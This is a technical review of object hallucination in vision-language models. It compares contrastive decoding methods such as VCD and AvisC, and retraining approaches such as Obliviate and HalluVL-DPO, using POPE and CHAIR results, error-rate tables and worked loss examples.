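The way a program reads a model's answer can change the model's score. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes a common shortcut that compares the scores of one "yes" token and one "no" token, neither of which LLaVA-1.5 produces. Using eight tokens instead changed F1 on adversarial questions by 6.13 points, more than the gain reported in five of the six papers surveyed. Nine methods for reducing hallucination at generation time did not beat the corrected baseline. The main test covered only one model, in a compressed version.

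### VCD can exchange one error for another

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's precision on adversarial questions from 0.721 to 0.847, but lowered recall from 0.911 to 0.753 and F1 from 0.805 to 0.797. On 3,000 questions, that would mean about 325 fewer invented objects and 237 more missed ones. VCD raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by only 0.004.

Other studies found the opposite trade for LLaVA-1.5. The error rates below, all for adversarial questions, follow from the published scores.

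| Model and test | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, GQA images, sampling | 29% → 37% | 21% → 11% | 75.1% → 76.1% | VCD's developers |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO images, greedy | 9% → 21% | 24% → 15% | 83.6% → 81.9% | Yin and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35% → 14% | 9% → 25% | 77.9% → 80.8% | Xu and colleagues |
| MiniGPT-4 | 39% → 35% | 21% → 18% | 70.0% → 73.4% | Xu and colleagues |
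| Qwen2.5-VL | 5% → 6% | 22% → 20% | 86.4% → 86.8% | Xu and colleagues |

In the first row, accuracy and F1 both rose although the model invented more objects. Only MiniGPT-4, the one model here with a frozen backbone, clearly improved on both kinds of error.

Yin and colleagues explain why VCD often increases "yes" answers. Given a noisy picture, LLaVA-1.5 mostly answers "no", so subtracting those scores favours "yes". This improves accuracy when the model says "no" too often and lowers it otherwise. The explanation does not account for the result of Xu and colleagues. Their unaltered LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to about 63% of the questions, compared with 43% for Yin and colleagues. Differences in the prompt or in how each team read the answers could explain the gap.

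With sound, the shift goes the other way. Qwen2-Audio tends to answer "yes" to silence, so subtracting that response favours "no". Judging from the scores Hsu and colleagues report, audio-aware decoding with a prompt to focus on the audio cut the model's wrong "yes" answers about random sounds from 81% to 33%. Missed sounds rose by much less, from 5% to 14%, so the model did get better at telling present sounds from absent ones.

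On adversarial sounds, wrong "yes" answers fell from 83% to 58%, but missed sounds rose from 19% to 50%. Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.0%, below random guessing, while F1 rose from 0.247 to 0.435 because it counts only "no" answers as successes. Allouche and Keshet reimplemented the method because the original code was not available, and found that F1 fell on the same kind of question.

### Does subtraction target hallucinations?

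Yin and colleagues tested two crude substitutes for contrastive decoding. One told the model to answer "yes" if possible, and the other chose "yes" when "yes" and "no" were nearly tied. Neither uses new information about the image, but on random COCO questions the second raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 87.1% to 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for the contrastive decoding method VCD.

They also applied the filter for unlikely words without subtraction. On adversarial GQA questions, this raised accuracy under sampling from 75.1% to 76.3%, almost matching VCD's 76.4%. On random questions, the filter accounted for only 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain, so their claim that it explains nearly all of the gain is too strong. For descriptions under greedy decoding, VCD increased hallucination, raising CHAIRₛ from 21.6% to 25.4%.

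Bendre and colleagues found that VCD raised the "yes" score by an average of 3.3 for 257 wrong "yes" answers and 3.6 for 3,453 correct ones. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". If VCD targeted hallucinations, it should have lowered the score more when the object was absent. A constant adjustment did better than VCD, although the team chose the constant that gave the best accuracy on the test questions.

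They then tested descriptions on three models:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIRₛ | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CHAIRₛ | InternVL3-8B, CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the filter only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Replacing VCD's correction with random numbers gave LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIRₛ of 51.4%. VCD's correction was no more useful here than this noise, which contains no information about the picture.

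*CONCOR*, from November 2026, is a partial reply. Chen and colleagues gave models 2,000 COCO pictures with five possible objects each and measured how subtraction changed the lead of the right object, before any filtering. They compared VCD with three relatives. ICD compares the normal prompt with a misleading one, SID keeps only the image vectors that seem least important, and AvisC alters the visual vectors according to attention. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer were:

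| Method | Questions where the right object gained | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD again fails, but AvisC nearly always favours the right object. On POPE, AvisC also lowered wrong "yes" answers from 8.1% to 7.0% and missed objects from 25.6% to 24.0%. VCD's failure therefore doesn't rule out every form of contrastive decoding.

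However, the right object can become more likely to be chosen without any new information. If the comparison run gives all five options the same score, subtracting that score with α = 1 doubles the existing gaps between them. The most likely answer stays the same, but under sampling the model chooses it more often. Chen and colleagues' main results use sampling, so part of AvisC's gain could come from this effect. Comparing AvisC with greedy decoding on the same questions would show how much of the gain remains.

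Some methods do report gains over greedy decoding. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its method had the lowest CHAIR scores and the best results on adversarial POPE questions when all methods decoded greedily. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports up to 10.2% higher accuracy than greedy decoding on POPE. Its method also made the split between "yes" and "no" answers more even, so it too needs to be compared with a constant adjustment.

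### Costs in speed and correct detail

Contrastive decoding runs the backbone twice for each word, which can nearly double the computation. Removing the image reduces the computation in the second run, because image vectors often make up most of the input. SID also saves time by rerunning only the later layers on a few image vectors. LIME needs more computation because each of its optimisation steps works backwards through the relevance calculation. Allouche and Keshet acknowledge that this may rule it out where time or computing power is limited.

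Subtraction also penalises correct words that the text already makes likely, such as "fork" when the image shows a fork beside a knife. LIME lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell by 3.2 percentage points, so some of the improvement may come from captions that mention fewer objects.

A model may also lose the ability to decline questions it can't answer. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to name dishes in photographs. With VCD, the models declined only 3 times in 21,816 responses. This was largely because the prompt did not invite them to decline, but adding an invitation did not fully solve the problem. The invitation had a stronger effect when the picture was noisy, so subtracting the noisy run removed some justified refusals.

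Zhang and colleagues' remedy leaves the invitation out of the subtraction:

s = g + α(c − r).

Here g is the score with the real image and the invitation, c the score with the real image alone, and r the score with the noisy image alone. On photographs taken by blind people, the method averaged 7.4 points more than the best competing method on a measure that credits both correct answers and justified refusals. Because of the third run, generation took 1.41 times as long as VCD with the same invitation.

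### Does a successful correction reveal the cause?

Ren and colleagues take NoLan's gains as further evidence that language priors cause most object hallucinations. The M3ID paper likewise attributes hallucination to excessive reliance on the prior rather than poor understanding of the image. But subtracting a prior can also correct errors that begin with weak perception.

Suppose a model is deciding whether a picture contains a knife, and there is none. Let b be the language prior in favour of "yes" and e the evidence from the image, both in log-odds. The ordinary score is b + e. Without the image it is b, so contrastive decoding gives

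(1 + α)(b + e) − αb = b + (1 + α)e.

The table uses b = 0.6 and α = 1 throughout and changes only what the encoder reports.

| Encoder | Evidence e | Chance of "yes", ordinary | Chance of "yes", after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| detects clearly that there is no knife | −3.0 | 8% | under 1% |
| detects it only faintly | −0.4 | 55% | 45% |
| mistakes another object for a knife | +0.4 | 73% | 80% |

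When the evidence is faint, as in the second row, the model would normally answer "yes". A better encoder would correct this. Subtraction would too, because it amplifies the faint evidence, so the fact that subtraction works does not show whether the prior was too strong or the evidence too weak. If the encoder has mistaken another object for a knife, subtraction makes the error worse.

LIME's results are similarly ambiguous. In 100 questions about objects that were present, Allouche and Keshet found that LIME raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's image relevance that fell on the object from 27% to 35%, without using the object's location. The image vectors evidently contained information that the model had underused, but this does not explain why a model invents an absent object.

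The failure of VCD does not rule out the language model as a source of hallucination either. A noisy image makes LLaVA-1.5 answer "no", which may have little to do with which objects the text makes likely. It would be better to run a frozen model with and without the image, as suggested earlier. If the invented object scored higher with the image, that would suggest that the error came from the encoder or connector, or that the language model processed their output incorrectly.

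Bendre and colleagues come closest to this test, although they used a noisy image and LLaVA-1.5, whose backbone was trained. The model gave 66.5% of the invented objects in its descriptions a higher score with the clear image than with the noisy one, compared with 61.1% of the real objects. Many invented objects therefore seem to get some support from the picture. But the model probably wrote these descriptions with VCD, which would favour words whose scores were higher with the clear image.

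## Which parts must be retrained to reduce hallucination?

Contrastive decoding does not change a model's weights, but developers can also retrain the encoder, the connector, the language model's output layer or the whole language model. Some version of each kind of retraining has lowered hallucination scores, but most of these methods also make models miss more of the objects that are present. No study compares retraining the different parts under equal conditions.

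The choice of which parts to train matters for developers who froze the language model to protect its abilities. If they train only the encoder or the connector, the model's answers to text-only prompts stay the same, because text never passes through those parts. Training any part of the language model can change those answers.

### Training the encoder and the connector

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of the parts in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They generated images designed to mislead models and wrote 1,200 questions about them, covering shape, position, counting and five other properties. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-13B on 960 of these examples. They also trained the vision encoder, which LLaVA's usual recipe leaves frozen, because they suspected that some errors begin there.

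The model's correct answers on the 240 questions held back for testing rose from 55 to 71, and 11 of the 16 extra correct answers were about position or shape. The training did little to reduce object hallucination. On questions about whether an object exists, the model got one more open question right and one more yes-or-no question wrong, and its F1 on POPE fell from 85.9% to 84.8%.

Huang and colleagues also trained the parts separately and found that training all of them gave the best overall results. They judged this partly on the yes-or-no version of their test, where full training raised accuracy from 55.7% to 58.8%, a gain of about seven correct answers. Differences of that size are too small to rank the parts.

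Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with VisionWeaver, a model that combines several image encoders. Training the vision part along with the connectors and language model raised POPE accuracy from 88.6% to 89.5%. The published precision and recall imply that the gain came from missing fewer of the objects present. The share missed fell from 18.6% to 16.7% by this calculation, while the share of absent objects the model affirmed rose slightly, from 4.1% to 4.3%.

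Jing and colleagues targeted absent objects more directly. They had GPT-4 alter correct captions by adding one to three objects that were not in the image or removing objects that were, then trained CLIP to score the correct caption higher by a set margin. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE still rose by less than one percentage point.

A method that trains only the connector comes from Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*. They compared the connector's average output for a picture with every word vector in the language model. In their example, a connector that matched a few words very strongly led to an invented object, while one with more evenly spread matches did not. They suggest that the connector becomes overconfident about irrelevant details, and they add noise to its output during training.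 The loss is

L = β · D(p(z | v) ‖ r(z)) + E[−log p(y | z, q)],

where v is the encoder's output, z the connector's noisy output, r a fixed reference distribution, q the prompt and y the correct description. The first term limits how much z can reveal about the picture, and the second rewards keeping what the description needs. The weight β is larger when the matches are concentrated on a few words.

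With 5,000 training examples, the method reduced hallucination in MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 on two tests. The language model stayed frozen, so the improvement must have come from the vectors it received. However, the connector may not have caused the original errors, because it could have learned to produce vectors that counteract a language prior.

### Contrastive training with altered pictures

To correct the visual errors they had diagnosed, Xu and colleagues train on the pairs of pictures described earlier, in which small pixel changes make the model reverse its answer. Let t be the vector for the text, z⁺ the vector for the original picture, z⁻ the vector for the altered one, and cos the cosine similarity. The contrastive loss is

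L_contra = −log [exp(cos(t, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(t, z⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(t, z⁻)/τ))].

The loss is 0.69 if the text is equally similar to both pictures. With τ = 0.05, the paper's value, the loss falls to 0.31 if the text's similarity to the original is higher by 0.05, and to 0.02 if it is higher by 0.2. The total loss is the ordinary loss for generating the correct answer, which is meant to preserve the model's language abilities, plus a quarter of this loss.

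Although the diagnosis concerns vision, the training applies LoRA to the language model, the connector and the encoder. The learning rate for the language model is ten times that for the connector and 20 times that for the encoder. The results therefore cannot show that correcting the visual part alone was enough. The method also means that MiniGPT-4's language model is no longer frozen.

The table shows results for POPE's adversarial questions. The error rates follow from the published precision and recall.

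| Model | Accuracy | Absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 77.9% → 84.1% | 35% → 22% | 9% → 10% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.0% → 77.1% | 39% → 17% | 21% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% → 87.7% | 5% → 10% | 22% → 15% |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but only LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much less without missing many more of the objects that were present. Qwen2.5-VL became more accurate but wrongly answered "yes" about twice as many absent objects. Its hallucination rate also rose on POPE's random questions, from about 1% to 2%.

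To test their diagnosis, Xu and colleagues replaced the altered pictures with false captions written by GPT-5.5. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.2% to only 84.9%, compared with 88.1% for the altered pictures. They conclude that the gain depends on correcting visual errors. But the search for altered pictures targeted LLaVA's weaknesses, while GPT-5.5 wrote its captions without such a search. A fairer test would use false captions that LLaVA tends to accept as true.

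The improvement also hardly carried over to descriptions. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRₛ fell from 50.8% to 49.4%, and its CHAIRᵢ from 14.2% to 13.7%.

### Changing only the output layer

A language model's output layer turns the final vector h at the current position into a score for each possible word w,

s(w) = u_w · h,

where u_w is a learned vector for that word. It contains about 2% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, a paper presented in 2026 by some of the researchers behind POPE, this layer is the main source of hallucination.

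Li and colleagues covered one object with a black patch in each of 500 COCO training images. LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported the hidden object 51% of the time. Simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors detected that the object was missing in about 95% of cases, even at the last layer, while the model's own answers were right in 81%. The researchers infer that the output layer misinterprets correct information. But their classifiers averaged the vectors from many positions, while the output layer uses only the vector at the last position, so the information could have been lost before it got there.

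Their remedy, Obliviate, needs no new labels. The model describes images from its own training data again, and a program compares each description with the labels. Any object that the labels do not support counts as a learned bias. The program cuts out the phrase that mentions it, such as "and a dining table", and the team trains only the output layer with

L = L_correct + α Σ log p(invented phrase | image, prompt, preceding text).

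L_correct is the ordinary loss on correct answers, and the second term makes the invented phrases less likely. LLaVA-1.5 received 12,000 descriptions with invented objects and 36,000 other examples. The other models received 2,000 such descriptions and 8,000 other examples.

The table shows results for models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The first two columns of figures come from the images with covered objects and the originals, and the omissions are calculated from the published scores. The last column comes from a separate test of descriptions.

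| Model | Covered objects affirmed | Present objects denied | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51% → 16% | 5% → 18% | 46.7% → 34.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49% → 23% | 6% → 16% | 44.7% → 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 34% → 20% | 7% → 14% | 17.7% → 16.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 34% → 30% | 6% → 8% | 19.7% → 19.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6% → 8% | 12% → 8% | 18.0% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22% → 10% | 4% → 8% | 15.7% → 15.3% |
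| Qwen2-VL-72B | 36% → 10% | 5% → 15% | 15.4% → 15.2% |

All the models except Qwen2-VL-2B answered "yes" for fewer covered objects but missed more objects that were present. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering "no" more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B originally answered "yes" to 73% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only 50%, so a general shift towards "no" would have raised its accuracy. The output layer can easily produce such a shift by changing the vectors for "yes" and "no". Comparing Obliviate with a constant adjustment to the "yes" score, as Bendre and colleagues did for contrastive decoding, would show how much of the gain this shift doesn't explain.

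Only the two LLaVA-1.5 models improved substantially in descriptions, and they also received nearly five times as many training examples as the other models. COCO's labels miss some objects, so the training probably also discourages a few true statements.

Even if the output layer causes these errors, it may not have learned them from text alone. Li and colleagues themselves attribute the errors to the multimodal training data.

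### Training the backbone to prefer grounded answers

Preference training gives a model two answers to the same question, one supported by the picture and one hallucinated. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the first more likely relative to the second. For an answer y to an input x, let

r(y) = log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)],

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. With y⁺ as the grounded answer and y⁻ as the hallucinated one, the loss is

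L = −E[log σ(β(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))],

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. At the start both values of r are zero, and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising r(y⁺) to 5 and lowering r(y⁻) to −15 reduces it to 0.13. Lowering them to −5 and −25 has the same effect, because only the difference counts. The grounded answer can therefore become less likely during training, as long as the hallucinated one becomes less likely still.

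Khayatan and colleagues developed HalluVL-DPO mainly to stop models from accepting false presuppositions. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and asked each model about them, adding true or false hints to the questions to get pairs of better and worse answers. They then used LoRA to train only the language model on 20,000 of these pairs. One version gives more weight to pairs whose answers clearly disagree, for example about whether an object is there.

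The table shows results for this version. The first three columns of figures are averages over the two image sets in HalluScope, their test of plausible objects and leading questions. The fourth comes from CP-Bench, which also includes questions with true presuppositions.

| Model | False presuppositions rejected | Plausible absent objects affirmed | Present objects denied | True presuppositions accepted | CHAIRₛ |
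|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6% → 85% | 42% → 19% | 5% → 16% | 100% → 72% | 53% → 15% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58% → 83% | 15% → 15% | 7% → 8% | 88% → 70% | 38% → 19% |

Examples of the right response made Qwen2-VL much better at rejecting false presuppositions, but no better at saying whether a plausible object was present when asked directly. This is consistent with a habit, inherited from the language model, of answering questions without challenging their premises, because the error fell without any sign of better perception or weaker associations. The habit could also have come from multimodal training, since Qwen2-VL's backbone was not frozen. Contrastive decoding with VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's rejection rate only from 6% to 8%.

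Both models also began to reject more than a quarter of the true presuppositions. The choice of training pairs contributes to this. When Khayatan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 pairs with a clear disagreement, it denied the presence of 25% of the objects that were there, compared with 12% after training on 9,000 pairs with subtler differences. In pairs with a clear disagreement, the preferred answer more often denies that an object is present.

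*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), targets the language prior more directly. The model first describes a picture. Some of its sentences, mostly later ones, are then replaced with sentences about an object that is not in the picture but often appears alongside those that are. The model writes these replacements without seeing the picture, starting from a phrase such as "A knife appears". DPO then trains the model to prefer the original description to the altered one.

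Training LLaVA-1.5 against its own text-only guesses, using 23,000 pairs, reduced hallucination in its descriptions. Its CHAIRₛ fell from 51.0% to 38.1% and its CHAIRᵢ from 13.7% to 9.2%. To show that using the model's own text-only guesses mattered, Lu and colleagues would need to compare them with equally false sentences written by another model or based on another picture.

The F1 score on POPE hardly changed, going from 85.9% to 85.6%. By contrast, the contrastive training of Xu and colleagues improved answers to questions much more than it improved descriptions. Xu and colleagues trained on short answers, while Lu and colleagues trained on descriptions, so the form of the training examples may matter as much as the part of the model that changes. Similarly, when Khayatan and colleagues left out one kind of training pair at a time, most omissions mainly hurt results on tests whose questions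 resembled the omitted pairs.

### Lost objects, shorter descriptions and general ability

The table compares three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The teams used different tests for omissions and different settings for descriptions, so only large differences are informative.

| Method | Weights trained | Examples | Descriptions with an invented object | Present objects denied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
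| Contrastive training | encoder, connector and language model | 6,000 | 51% → 49% | 9% → 10% | Xu and colleagues |
| Obliviate | output layer | 48,000 | 47% → 35% | 5% → 18% | Li and colleagues |
| HalluVL-DPO | language model | 20,000 | 53% → 15% | 5% → 16% | Khayatan and colleagues |

Preference training can make a model answer "yes" far too rarely. Xu and colleagues tested CHiP-DPO, another method of this kind, on all the yes-or-no questions in MME. Before this training, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 92% of the questions for which that was the correct answer. Afterwards, it did so for only 33%.

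It can also shorten descriptions. Khayatan and colleagues built description pairs for Qwen2-VL in three ways. In the first, the preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and the rejected ones 185, and training only on those pairs cut the length of the model's descriptions by more than 70%. They then added two kinds of pair in which the preferred and rejected descriptions were nearly equal in length, but a third of the description pairs in the final mixture still came from the first method. Without the lengths of the final descriptions, or the share of real objects they mention, it is hard to say how much of the fall in CHAIR reflects better accuracy.

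The effect of retraining on general ability varied by model. HalluVL-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the perception part of MME by 12% and its MM-Vet score from 38.0 to 35.6. Qwen2-VL's MME perception score fell by less than 1%, and its MM-Vet score rose slightly. Obliviate improved all seven models' scores on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended answers about images.

None of these tests measures text-only skill. ScienceQA includes questions without pictures, but Khayatan and colleagues used only those with pictures. Developers could avoid the risk to text-only skill by switching off the LoRA corrections, or restoring the original output layer, whenever a conversation contains no image. The altered models' text-only answers would still be worth testing, because they could show whether training had weakened a language prior.

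Retraining a model for other purposes can add hallucinations. Zhou, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models*, took 100 hallucination-free answers from LLaVA-1.5 and checked the same cases after further training. On average, hallucinations appeared in 13 cases with adapters (small trained layers inserted into the language model), 17 with LoRA and 25 with prefix-tuning, which adds trained vectors to the input. Because all 100 answers started without hallucinations, the test could not show whether training also removed any.

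Zhou and colleagues suggest that adapters did best because they leave the original weights unchanged. But LoRA and prefix-tuning also leave them unchanged, so that cannot explain why adapters did better.

### What success outside the backbone would mean

A language prior could still be the cause of hallucination even if training the encoder or connector reduced it as much as training the backbone. In the earlier example of the absent knife, a prior of 0.6 and evidence of −0.4 gave a 55% chance of "yes". Training the backbone might lower the prior to −0.4, or training the encoder might strengthen the evidence to −1.4. Either change alone brings the total to −0.8 and the chance of "yes" to 31%.

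Removing the picture would distinguish the two models. Without it, the model with the retrained backbone would answer "yes" 40% of the time, while the one with the retrained encoder would still answer "yes" 65% of the time.

Li and colleagues came closest to making this kind of comparison within the language model, in a test on LLaVA-NeXT-7B. On the images with covered objects, F1 rose from 81.9% to 83.4% when they trained only the output layer. It fell to 80.4% when they trained the full model and to 77.6% with LoRA. They take this as support for changing only the output layer. But the part of their loss that suppresses invented phrases has no lower limit, because log p keeps falling as p approaches zero. Training every layer with it can damage the model in ways that a loss with a lower limit, such as DPO, might avoid.

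A fair comparison would start from one model whose backbone had always been frozen. Researchers would train the encoder, the connector, the output layer and the whole backbone separately, with the same examples and loss, and choose the best learning rate for each. Tuning matters because training settings can change the results substantially. When Khayatan and colleagues reproduced Antidote, an earlier preference method, LLaVA-1.5 rejected 40% of false presuppositions with the original settings and 82% after a search for better ones. That difference is far larger than the gap between tuned Antidote and HalluVL-DPO.
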